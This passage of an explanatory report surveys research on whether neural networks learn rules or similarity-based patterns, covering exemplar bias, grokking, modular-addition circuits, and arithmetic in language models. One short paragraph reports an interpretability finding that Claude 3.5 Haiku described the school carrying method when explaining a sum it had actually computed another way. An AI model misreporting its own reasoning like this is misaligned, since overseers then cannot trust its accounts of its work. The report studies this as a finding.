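| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either name | Either name |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the learner's answer shows only which feature it prefers. Dasgupta and colleagues measure this *feature-level bias* by how far accuracy is from 50%. The zero-shot condition checks that the learner has learned the colours and can apply them to an unfamiliar shape.

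Partial exposure distinguishes the two kinds of learner. The purple diamond and purple circle are both feps, and the two diamonds have different names, so colour alone explains every example. A learner that looks for the simplest rule will call the green circle a dax. For a learner that goes by overall similarity, the green circle matches a dax in colour and a fep in shape, so similarity favours neither name. *Exemplar bias* is accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure, and it is zero for a learner that uses a rule.

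Dasgupta and colleagues rely on earlier psychology research instead of testing people themselves, so their comparison between people and networks is indirect. The two groups also did not see the same examples. The earlier research found that people tend to name objects by shape when the cues conflict. Under partial exposure, Dasgupta and colleagues expect people typically to classify by colour, as the rule predicts.

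In one of their tests, a small recurrent network had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The distracting feature was the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds of review. After training, the network was tested on reviews of one sentiment that contained the word. It was 84% accurate when no training reviews contained "film". Accuracy fell to 30.1% when training also included reviews with the word, all of the opposite sentiment, and was 19.7% in the cue-conflict condition.

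The fall of 54 percentage points is larger than similarity alone would predict, since a learner relying on similarity would be undecided and score about 50%. The word was also easier for the network to learn than the sentiment, so the fall combines exemplar bias with a preference for one feature. To separate the two effects, Dasgupta and colleagues trained larger networks on photographs of faces with six pairs of attributes, such as sex and hair colour. The stronger a network's preference for the distracting attribute, the more its accuracy fell under partial exposure. But the results implied that accuracy would fall somewhat even if the two attributes were equally easy to learn, which is the best evidence for exemplar bias in this work.

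Blond men are rare in that set of photographs. Networks that had seen no blond people in training recognised blond men as men 75.1% of the time. Adding blond women to the training set reduced this to 60.2%, although a rule that had worked without the new photographs would still have worked with them. The strength of the correlation between being blond and being a woman does not explain the drop. Dasgupta and colleagues tested other mixtures of photographs in which the two attributes were just as strongly correlated but the training set included some blond men, and accuracy hardly fell.

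They conclude that standard networks are feature-biased and exemplar-based. This fits the digit experiments, but none of their tests used digits, and they define "rule" more narrowly than this report does. In their protocol, a learner counts as rule-based if it ignores the distracting feature, however it detects the other one. A network that ignored the colour of every digit could count as rule-based even if it recognised the shapes by adding up matches with templates.

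The conclusion also does not hold for all networks. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When small transformers learned artificial examples through training, which stores them in the weights, their answers were entirely rule-based. When the examples appeared only in the input, as in a prompt, their answers were based on similarity to those examples.

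Even with examples in its input, a language model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on rules, while one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity. Size may not be the only reason for the difference. Chan and colleagues found no such effect of size in the transformers they trained on artificial data, but those transformers did apply rules to new examples in the input after training on sequences that required rules.

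## What theory says about the solutions that training favours

Every training set, like the examples of daxes and feps, is consistent with more than one way of answering new cases. MNIST has labels for only a tiny share of possible images. A classifier could name every ordinary digit correctly but answer "3" whenever there is ink in the top left corner. It would fit the training set perfectly, because that corner is blank in every training image, and it would pass the standard test too.

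Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives a smaller example. Suppose a learner is shown that the correct answers for 2, 4, 6 and 8 are the numbers themselves. Most people would expect the answer for 7 to be 7, but the function "repeat an even number and subtract one from an odd number" also fits these pairs, and it gives 6. Which function the learner adopts therefore depends on its inductive bias. In a neural network, this bias comes from the design, the starting weights and the training method, and some of its effects can be derived mathematically.

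### Weights that training never changes

A neuron in the first hidden layer computes the total z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Raising the weight wᵢ by a small amount raises z by that amount times the pixel xᵢ. If δ stands for how fast the cost rises with z, the cost therefore rises with wᵢ at the rate δ × xᵢ. Backpropagation calculates δ, the neuron's *error signal*, and gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, by a step whose size depends on the learning rate η:

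change in wᵢ = −η × δ × xᵢ

If pixel i is blank in every training image, xᵢ is always 0, so training never changes the pixel's weight. The weight keeps its random starting value, as in the speckled corners of the weight pictures. Adding layers or choosing another cost function makes no difference, since these affect only δ.

Two common practices change the weights of always-blank pixels. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, an unused weight falls to about 37% of its starting value after 20,000 steps, so the network gradually stops responding to ink at that pixel. Many programs also rescale the pixels to an average of 0, which makes blank pixels negative. The weights of always-blank pixels then change, but all by the same amount because their inputs are identical, so together they act as one more bias.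 The network doesn't learn what ink in those places would mean in either case.

Suppose the small digit network is given a 7 shifted so far to the right that 40 of its inked pixels land where the training images were always blank. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1/28, or 0.036, those 40 pixels together add a little random noise, changing a neuron's total by about √40 × 0.036 = 0.23, upwards in some neurons and downwards in others. The shift does more harm by moving ink away from the places where trained weights would have counted it.

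In a convolutional network the problem can arise in the later layers. Where the training images were always blank, the first layer's outputs hardly vary from image to image, so later weights that apply only to those places either keep their initial values or change as a bias would during training. This may partly explain why the plain network did so badly on the shifted digits in MNIST-C.

Shifting the training digits around the frame puts ink near the border, so training can adjust the weights there. The network then learns about each position from the ink that appears there, which would explain the repeated templates that Pearce and colleagues found.

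### A network that copies only even numbers

Marcus used the same calculation against the view, familiar from the past-tense dispute, that networks can explain human thought without rules or variables. He trained a network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs to copy binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 ten-digit patterns, it mastered the task. He then trained a network only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. Given ten 1s, this network produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden neurons and layers did not help. When Marcus informally gave people a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

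The failure has two causes. The weights leading from the last input never changed, because that input was always 0. The weights leading into the last output did change, but its correct value was always 0, so training drove that output to 0. Backpropagation adjusts the weights into each output using only that output's own error, so training the other nine outputs to copy their inputs did not train the last one to do the same. Marcus accepts that the network's answer is a reasonable conclusion from its data, but argues that people reach a different one.

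Only the first cause matters much for digit classifiers. Copying requires a new output for every new input, while a digit classifier only has to assign a new image to one of the ten labels it was trained on. Marcus accepts that networks can often do this. His experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a network can learn a rule for recognising digits, but it shows that what a network learns about some inputs may not extend to others whose weights were never trained.

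Marcus tested whether the network simply needed more experience with the last digit. He first trained a network to copy both odd and even numbers, then trained it to reverse numbers using only even examples. It still failed to reverse odd numbers. People who learn that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH readily turn SOC into COS, though neither example contains an S, an O or a C.

### Sharing weights and changing the input

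Critics of Marcus's early drafts proposed a network with one input and one output that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time. Its input is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, even if it trains only on even numbers, so it learns to copy both and correctly copies the final 1 of an odd number. Marcus agreed that this works, but objected that the network is another form of the program "repeat for each digit: copy it", and that its success comes mostly from the machinery for moving along the string.

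Convolutional networks use the same idea. When one weight serves every position p in the image, training adds up the changes from all of them:

change in w = −η × (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … )

Ink anywhere in the image therefore trains the weight used at every position. This removes the limit in layers that share weights, though it can return in layers that do not. Marcus could still object that the designer, not the training, supplied the principle that position is irrelevant. That objection matters for a theory of how children learn, but much less to someone who wants a reliable digit reader and can build in whatever helps.

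Another reply is to describe the inputs differently. A network that receives a number as a single quantity, instead of as ten separate digits, can copy any number with one weight of 1. Marcus calls this a copy instruction in disguise. More generally, a good description can ensure that new inputs are made of familiar parts. Marcus answers that some new inputs will always contain an unfamiliar part, and that if a particular description lets the network succeed, the credit belongs to whoever chose it. Similarly, a digit classifier that received the number of holes as an input could read a digit at the edge of the frame, but the program that counted the holes would have done the difficult part.

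Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, saw nothing wrong with a network that fails on features it has never met. Animals have the same limitation. Cats raised without any horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop the neurons that respond to horizontal edges. Elman also showed that a network can handle a new combination of familiar parts. He trained one to predict the next word in simple sentences where "boy" was never the object of a verb. Early in training, the network rated "boy" much less likely than other human nouns to follow "talks to". After 10,000 training trials it predicted "boy" there as well, because the word had appeared in otherwise similar contexts to "girl" and "Bob".

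This is generalisation by similarity, and it works only where the training data shows which items are alike. "Boy" shared many contexts with other nouns, but a border pixel that was always blank was never inked alongside any other pixel, so the data doesn't show which pixels it resembles.

### Averages first, then pairs of pixels

The formula for weight changes also shows what a network learns first. Take a single neuron that has to tell 3s from 7s, with a target of +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. If its weights start close to zero, its output is at first nearly the same for every image, so the error signal depends only on the label. Averaged over equal numbers of 3s and 7s, the first change in each weight is then proportional to

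(average brightness of the pixel in 3s) − (average brightness of the pixel in 7s)

The neuron's first template is therefore the average 3 minus the average 7. The average image of a class is called its *mean*. For example, the mean of the 0s is a blurred ring, and the mean of the 1s is a blurred stroke.

The *covariance* of two pixels measures whether they tend to be bright together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Suppose half of all 1s slant to the right, and one pixel at the top right and one at the bottom left have ink in exactly those 1s. The average of their product is ½ and the product of their averages is ¼, so their covariance is ¼. If ink at one pixel gave no information about the other, the covariance would be 0.

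Some differences between classes do not show up in the means or the covariances. Suppose an image has three pixels, and one class contains the four patterns with an even number of inked pixels while the other contains the four with an odd number. In both classes each pixel has ink half the time and the covariance between any two pixels is 0, yet counting the inked pixels separates the classes perfectly. Telling them apart requires a *higher-order* statistic, one that involves three or more pixels at once. Whether a loop is closed also depends on many pixels together.

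Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested whether networks learn these statistics in order. They trained copies of a standard convolutional network, all with the same starting weights, each on either the CIFAR-10 photographs or one of three sets of substitute images. They tested every copy on real photographs throughout training. The table shows how long each copy trained on substitutes performed as well as the one trained on photographs.

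| Stand-in images | What they have in common with the photographs | Training steps with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per class | Mean and covariance only | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, a more accurate kind of generator | A closer match to the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

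The copy trained on the random images had only means and covariances to learn from. While the copy trained on photographs did no better, it had apparently gained nothing from any other statistic. This period lasted only 50 steps of 128 images each, which cover about an eighth of the training set. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in several other network designs and in a network already trained on a different set of photographs.

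One of those designs was a simple fully connected network, the same general type as the small digit network. In the long run, it did better on photographs when trained on the random images than when trained on images from the ten generative networks. Accurate means and covariances apparently helped it more than any higher-order statistics those generators could supply.

Refinetti and colleagues also worked out the order mathematically for a single neuron. Its weights first line up with the difference between the class means, then correct for covariance, and later respond to a statistic that involves four inputs at a time. The neuron computes a weighted sum throughout training, so its boundary between the classes is always a straight line. It therefore remains a template, though more complex statistics can improve it. An earlier paper, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing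 Complexity* (2019), described the functions themselves as growing more complex during training, starting from an essentially linear classifier, but left open how to measure their complexity.

### Stand-ins as test images

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on stand-ins. A network that relies only on means and covariances should fail one kind of test and pass another.

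In the first kind, they edited the images of one class as little as possible until their mean and covariance matched those of another class. Edited aeroplanes might still look like aeroplanes to a person but have the same mean and covariance as the birds. On CIFAR-10, one type of network labelled over 40% of such images as the new class after about 1,000 training steps. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the editing would almost never choose the new class. By the end of training, after about 65,000 steps, the share labelled as the new class had often fallen below 10%.

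In the second kind, they generated images that had the mean and covariance of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on these images also rose early in training and fell later. It peaked sooner, and at a lower level, on images that matched only each pixel's own range of values, with every pixel independent of the rest. Early in training, some networks labelled these independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. Network size made little difference to these results.

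MNIST was a partial exception, since accuracy on its stand-ins hardly fell. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the digits, because random images with the mean and covariance of a digit, and with pixel values kept within the normal range, are clearly recognisable as that digit. Stand-ins for photographed house numbers are harder to read, and those for CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or birds.

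For MNIST, this test cannot show whether a network uses more than pairs of pixels, because a network that had learned to look for loops would probably also label the recognisable fakes correctly. But the fakes do suggest that pairs of pixels contain most of what a classifier needs for MNIST. The bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues, whose scores use only pairs, reached about 98% accuracy on the MNIST test set. High accuracy on MNIST therefore gives little reason to believe that a network has learned anything as complex as a closed loop.

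The formula for weight changes also suggests when a network will learn only the simple statistics. Once the network labels the training images correctly and confidently, the error signals are close to zero and the weights barely change. On CIFAR-10, a network that relies on the simple statistics still makes many errors, so it keeps learning. When Shah and colleagues stacked digits on photographs, the digit alone was enough to fit every label, which would have left almost no error to drive learning about the photograph.

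### Rules and exceptions in the same weights

Sometimes the remaining errors follow no regularity, as with mislabelled digits, and the network can remove them only by memorising. Farné and colleagues designed their Rules-and-Facts model to calculate how far this interferes with learning a rule. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

- with probability 1 − ε, y = sign(w*·x / √d)
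- with probability ε, y is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin

The list w* contains the hidden weights of a "teacher", and dividing by √d only keeps the total at a convenient size. Labels of the first kind follow the teacher's rule, and labels of the second kind are "facts". The learner receives n labelled examples and is not told which are which.

Farné and colleagues then measure two errors. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher, and the memorisation error is the share of facts whose labels it fails to reproduce. A learner that had the teacher's weights but stored no facts would have a generalisation error of 0 and a memorisation error of 50%, while a lookup table that labelled new inputs at random would have the reverse. If only generalisation error counted, the facts would be noise, and failing to reproduce them would not worsen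 the learner's score.

Training minimises the errors on the examples plus a penalty on large weights, a form of *regularisation* whose strength is λ. Whatever the value of λ, a learner with a single template cannot do well on both scores. A template close to the teacher's gets only half of the coin tosses right, and changing it to fit the tosses moves it away from the teacher's.

A learner with spare capacity can do much better. The main one in the theory, a *kernel* method, compares a new input with every training example and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. It behaves like an extremely wide network whose first layer keeps its random weights. Let ρ be the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 for an input and itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. Farné and colleagues show that, for very long inputs, one can take the similarity to be

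K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

without changing either score, whatever the original kernel was, as long as a and b are chosen to match it. If each input has 3,000 numbers, two unrelated inputs typically have an overlap of about 0.018, and its square is only 0.0003. The bρ² part is therefore almost zero unless a training example comes back, which makes it useful for storing facts. The aρ parts add up to a single template, which can come close to the teacher's.

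With λ close to zero, any such learner with b above 0 reproduces every fact. How well it also learns the rule depends on the balance between a and b. When training penalises squared errors, the best balance is

a/b = 1 / (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This is about 1.06 if 10% of the examples are facts and 0.69 if 20% are, so storing more facts takes more capacity. If a is larger than this, the learner needs regularisation to generalise as well as possible, and the regularisation makes it forget some facts. If a is smaller, it remembers the facts but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common way of penalising errors, no balance is best for both remembering the facts and learning the rule.

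At the best balance, memorising adds little error. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples for each number in an input, the kernel learner reproduces every fact and is wrong on 20.84% of new inputs, compared with 20.08% for the best possible method. The gap matters more as the data grows, because the kernel learner eventually needs four times as many examples to halve its errors, while the best possible method needs only twice as many.

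### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, while each car had a random label that the network had to memorise. The training set had 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars, and the test set had 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

They trained a wide two-layer convolutional network and a four-layer one, each with about 2.7 million parameters, without regularisation. They then froze everything except the final weighted sum and recalculated that sum for many values of λ. For comparison, they did the same with a two-layer network whose frozen layers kept their random starting weights.

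With random layers, the network could memorise the cars, but at the λ that gave the best results on cats and dogs, it failed to reproduce many of the cars' random labels. Training the two layers improved both scores and reduced this conflict. The conflict disappeared in the four-layer network, which still gave all 1,228 cars their random labels at the λ that was best for cats and dogs.

The four-layer network's final sum used only 432 features, compared with 14,204 in the two-layer network. Before training, 432 features were too few to fit the random labels at any λ, so training must have changed the earlier layers in a way that helped store those labels. Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone made the difference, and their theory does not cover networks that learn their own features.

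The photographs also made the task easier than it is in the mathematical model, because every fact was a car and a network could tell the facts from the cats and dogs by appearance. In the model, nothing about an input shows whether its label is a fact. Random labels on some of the cats and dogs would have been a harder test, and closer to MNIST, where a badly drawn 4 may look more like a 9 than like other 4s.

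Even so, the experiment suggests that memorising some odd digits need not stop a classifier from treating the rest by a general method.

### Simple functions and rules

Theorists can solve these models because they are small or idealised, and the results do not always hold for real images. In theory, two kernels with the same a and b should perform identically, but Farné and colleagues found that two such kernels gave different results on the photographs of cats, dogs and cars. Refinetti and colleagues solved the case of one neuron but had to rely on experiments for deeper networks.

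A simple function can itself be a rule, so a preference for simple functions is not necessarily a preference for patterns over rules. The ink-counting rule for an 8 is also a template with equal weights, and a network could learn it from the class means alone. "Answer 8 if there are two closed loops" is just as short in words but depends on many pixels in combination. If networks learn simple statistics first, they should learn to count ink long before they learn to count loops, and on MNIST they may never need to count loops.

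The kernel learner blurs the distinction further. The aρ part of its calculation compares an input with every stored example, but the result is exactly the same as comparing the input with a single template. An observer who saw only the learner's answers could not tell whether it was using its stored examples or a fixed formula.

The order in which a network learns does not determine its final solution either. A network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, can fit all its training examples long before it begins, quite suddenly, to answer new sums correctly.

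## Tasks whose exact rule is known

Nobody can write down the exact rule for recognising a handwritten 3, so researchers have nothing to compare a digit classifier's method with. For addition, a short program can produce every correct answer, and mathematicians understand several ways of computing it, so someone who examines the inside of a trained network knows what to look for. Casper's secret labelling of MNIST images also had a known rule, but that rule was a comparison with a stored template image, which the rules of arithmetic don't involve.

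Most of this research uses modular addition, where sums wrap round at a fixed number called the *modulus*, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The number of possible problems is finite, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. With a modulus of 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add.

### Fitting the examples long before finding the rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of this kind. They represented each number with a different arbitrary symbol. The symbols gave no information about a number's digits or size, so the network had to learn from the examples how the numbers were related.

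Power and colleagues' most striking case was division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to 1,000,000 to get nearly all of them right. They call this late generalisation *grokking*. Anyone who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

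The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task that combined permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the two scores rose together. For some tables, the network did not learn to fill in the missing entries in the time allowed. One such table used the short formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the network failed on it even after memorising 95% of the entries.

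These successes are consistent with the failure in Marcus's copying experiment, in which one input was 0 throughout training. In a table of sums, every number appears in many training pairs, and only the pairing is new at test time. A network would fail in the same way on a number missing from every training pair.

### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks adds. The network was a single-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs of numbers modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much like adding hours on a clock.

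Each number a has the angle wa, where w is 360°/p multiplied by a whole number k, the *frequency*. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines two numbers using identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

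cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus, this happens only when c is the correct sum.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 72° further round than the one before. The 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and the 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give

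cosine: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sine: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, where the 2 is. The table shows the scores of all five possible answers for k = 1 and for k = 2. With k = 2, each number is 144° further round than the one before.

| Possible answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
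| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

The correct answer, 2, already scores highest with a single frequency, but 1 and 3 come fairly close. Those two score lowest at the second frequency, so 2 stands out much more clearly in the total.

With a large modulus, one frequency hardly separates the answers. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

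Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its outputs made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs, and replacing the outputs with this formula cut the loss on test problems by about 80%. A short description can therefore replace this network, but nobody has shown that one such as "flat stroke at the top, curve at the bottom" can replace a digit classifier.

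### Why the general method comes late

After working out the network's final method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on them increasingly for the training problems, while its test score stayed flat. The test score jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. The network had therefore built the general method well before its test score improved.

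Weight decay probably explains the change of method too. Once every training answer is right, it is nearly the only thing still changing the weights, and it favours whichever solution produces the same answers with smaller weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Varma and colleagues tested this account in 2023. They predicted, and then observed, that a network can lose a general method again if it continues training on too few examples, and that some networks generalise late but only partly.

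The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised late without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues saw late generalisation in a million-step run without weight decay. One proposed explanation is that instabilities in the training algorithm can have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

Late generalisation is not a sign that a network has found a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in algorithmic ones. They attribute it to the overall size of the weights. A network can easily fit its training data with large weights, but it does well on new data only if its weights are in a middle range. If it starts with very large weights, it therefore fits the training data early and reaches the middle range much later. This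 can happen in an image classifier whether or not there is a short rule for it to find.

### A different way round the circle

The identities multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. A transformer can do this with *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input contributes to the result. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and held the attention constant in some of them. The networks with constant attention still reached perfect test scores, but apparently by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

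An ordinary clock face shows why averaging works. The pairs 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The point midway between 12 and 1 is close to the rim, at 0.97 of the distance from the centre, and the point midway between 10 and 3 is at only 0.26. But both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, which meets the rim halfway between 12 and 1. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, so the network only has to identify the line. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because the lines cut the disc into slices, and they call adding the angles the Clock. The scores in the Pizza method are

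|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor on the left is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. A network can reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

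The strength of the attention and the width of the network determined which of the two methods a network learned. Many networks used neither. Among transformers with perfect test scores, only about 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Even when the exact rule is known, a perfect score does not show which procedure a network uses.

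In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. They studied hundreds of networks, treating all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. One was a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In its first layer after the attention, the group's activity formed the same filled disc as in a Pizza network, where a true Clock would have given a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account of how the network combines the two numbers needs revision, but their account of the circles and the final scoring still holds.

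*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that all these networks carry out the same abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder allows a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one number is in both sets. Each frequency in the network also favours a set of spaced candidates, though less sharply. Frequency 14 favours the right answer and those 8 or 16 away from it, but only the right answer is favoured by every frequency. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm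 of the modulus, and networks trained on many different moduli matched this.

### A rule made of patterns

There is a good case that the adding network follows a rule, because it gives the right answer for pairs that were not in its training data and a short formula predicts its outputs. But the formula also describes pattern-based recognition with wave-shaped templates.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron responded to a single frequency, and its signal was noisy and biased. Neurons that shared a frequency had their waves shifted by amounts spread evenly round the circle, so their errors cancelled out. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The network adds correctly even though no single neuron can add, so it is both a rule and a distributed pattern,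 much like Rumelhart and McClelland's honeycomb.

A network that contains templates may still have a rule. In the adding network, the partial matches add up to the correct answer for every pair, whereas in the bilinear digit classifier they sometimes added up to the wrong digit.

The rule the network has learned is still narrower than addition. The network accepts only 113 symbols as input, so it cannot add numbers outside its training range, as a rule for addition should allow. In the Pizza method, the margin by which the top answer wins also depends on the difference between the two numbers, although a rule for addition should depend only on their sum.

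Researchers have made less progress in explaining why training produces waves. According to He and colleagues, several frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the winner is whichever happens to start strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully answered the question, partly because it describes the weights as waves from the outset. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training pairs.

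### Sums inside a language model

Researchers have found less orderly methods in language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied several open models, including Llama 3, as they answered short sums in one pass. The answers depended mostly on a small set of neurons. Each responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers that fitted that pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy. They concluded that the models neither looked up memorised sums nor followed a general algorithm.

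*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, with a carried 1. A model's statement of a rule is therefore poor evidence that it used the rule.

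The last-digit path is close to a rule, because its result doesn't depend on the tens digits and a table of 100 entries would describe it completely. The size path only estimates the sum, but combining the two paths gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The method resembles McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, since both use several pieces of partial information to narrow down the answer.

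These studies examined models from 2024 or earlier, and looked only at sums done in a single pass. Long numbers are hard to add this way. In 999,999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the last column, and a model has a fixed number of layers in which to work this out. If it writes out the columns one at a time, each step needs only two digits and a carry, and the model can read back what it has written. It can also write and run a line of code to do the sum. Current models routinely do both, and are far more reliable at arithmetic this way. Using a bag of heuristics in a single pass therefore does not limit what the whole system can do, since the heuristics only have to be good enough to write the next step.

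### Answering directly and writing a program

The same difference appears in tasks other than sums. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave learners 200 examples labelled by a hidden rule and tested them on new ones. In one task, each example was a string of 100 binary digits, and its label depended on whether the number of 1s in ten secret positions was odd or even.

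When Singhal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code while it worked, to label new strings directly, it got 79% right. They also asked it for programs that would do the labelling, and kept the one of up to five that did best on examples set aside for this purpose. That program got 100% right. On a task about correctly nested brackets, direct labelling scored 59% and the chosen program scored 100%. For the ten secret positions, the model's programs did no better than guessing when it could not run code.

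Transformers trained on the same 200 examples also stayed near 50%. A small transformer trained on 100,000 examples fitted them perfectly but still scored 50.7% on new strings.

The examples contained enough information to identify the ten positions. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 44 strings are enough in principle. But any set of positions that leaves out even one of the ten gives no information about the label, so no partial solution is better than guessing and gradient descent has no partial progress to build on. This is the same difficulty, on a larger scale, as with the three-pixel images whose means and covariances were identical. Singhal and colleagues prove that, for a simplified form of gradient descent with fixed numerical precision, the number of examples needed grows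 at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible rules.

The language model had an advantage over the trained networks because it had already read about odd and even counts, nested brackets and tests for prime numbers. It probably finds a rule largely by recognising it, since its accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% when the label depended on whether a number plus 47 was prime. No method did meaningfully better than guessing when the labels were based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input.

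### Orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict very well without learning the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it predicted their positions accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance:

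F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The program's formulas made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned separate shortcuts for particular tasks rather than Newtonian mechanics.

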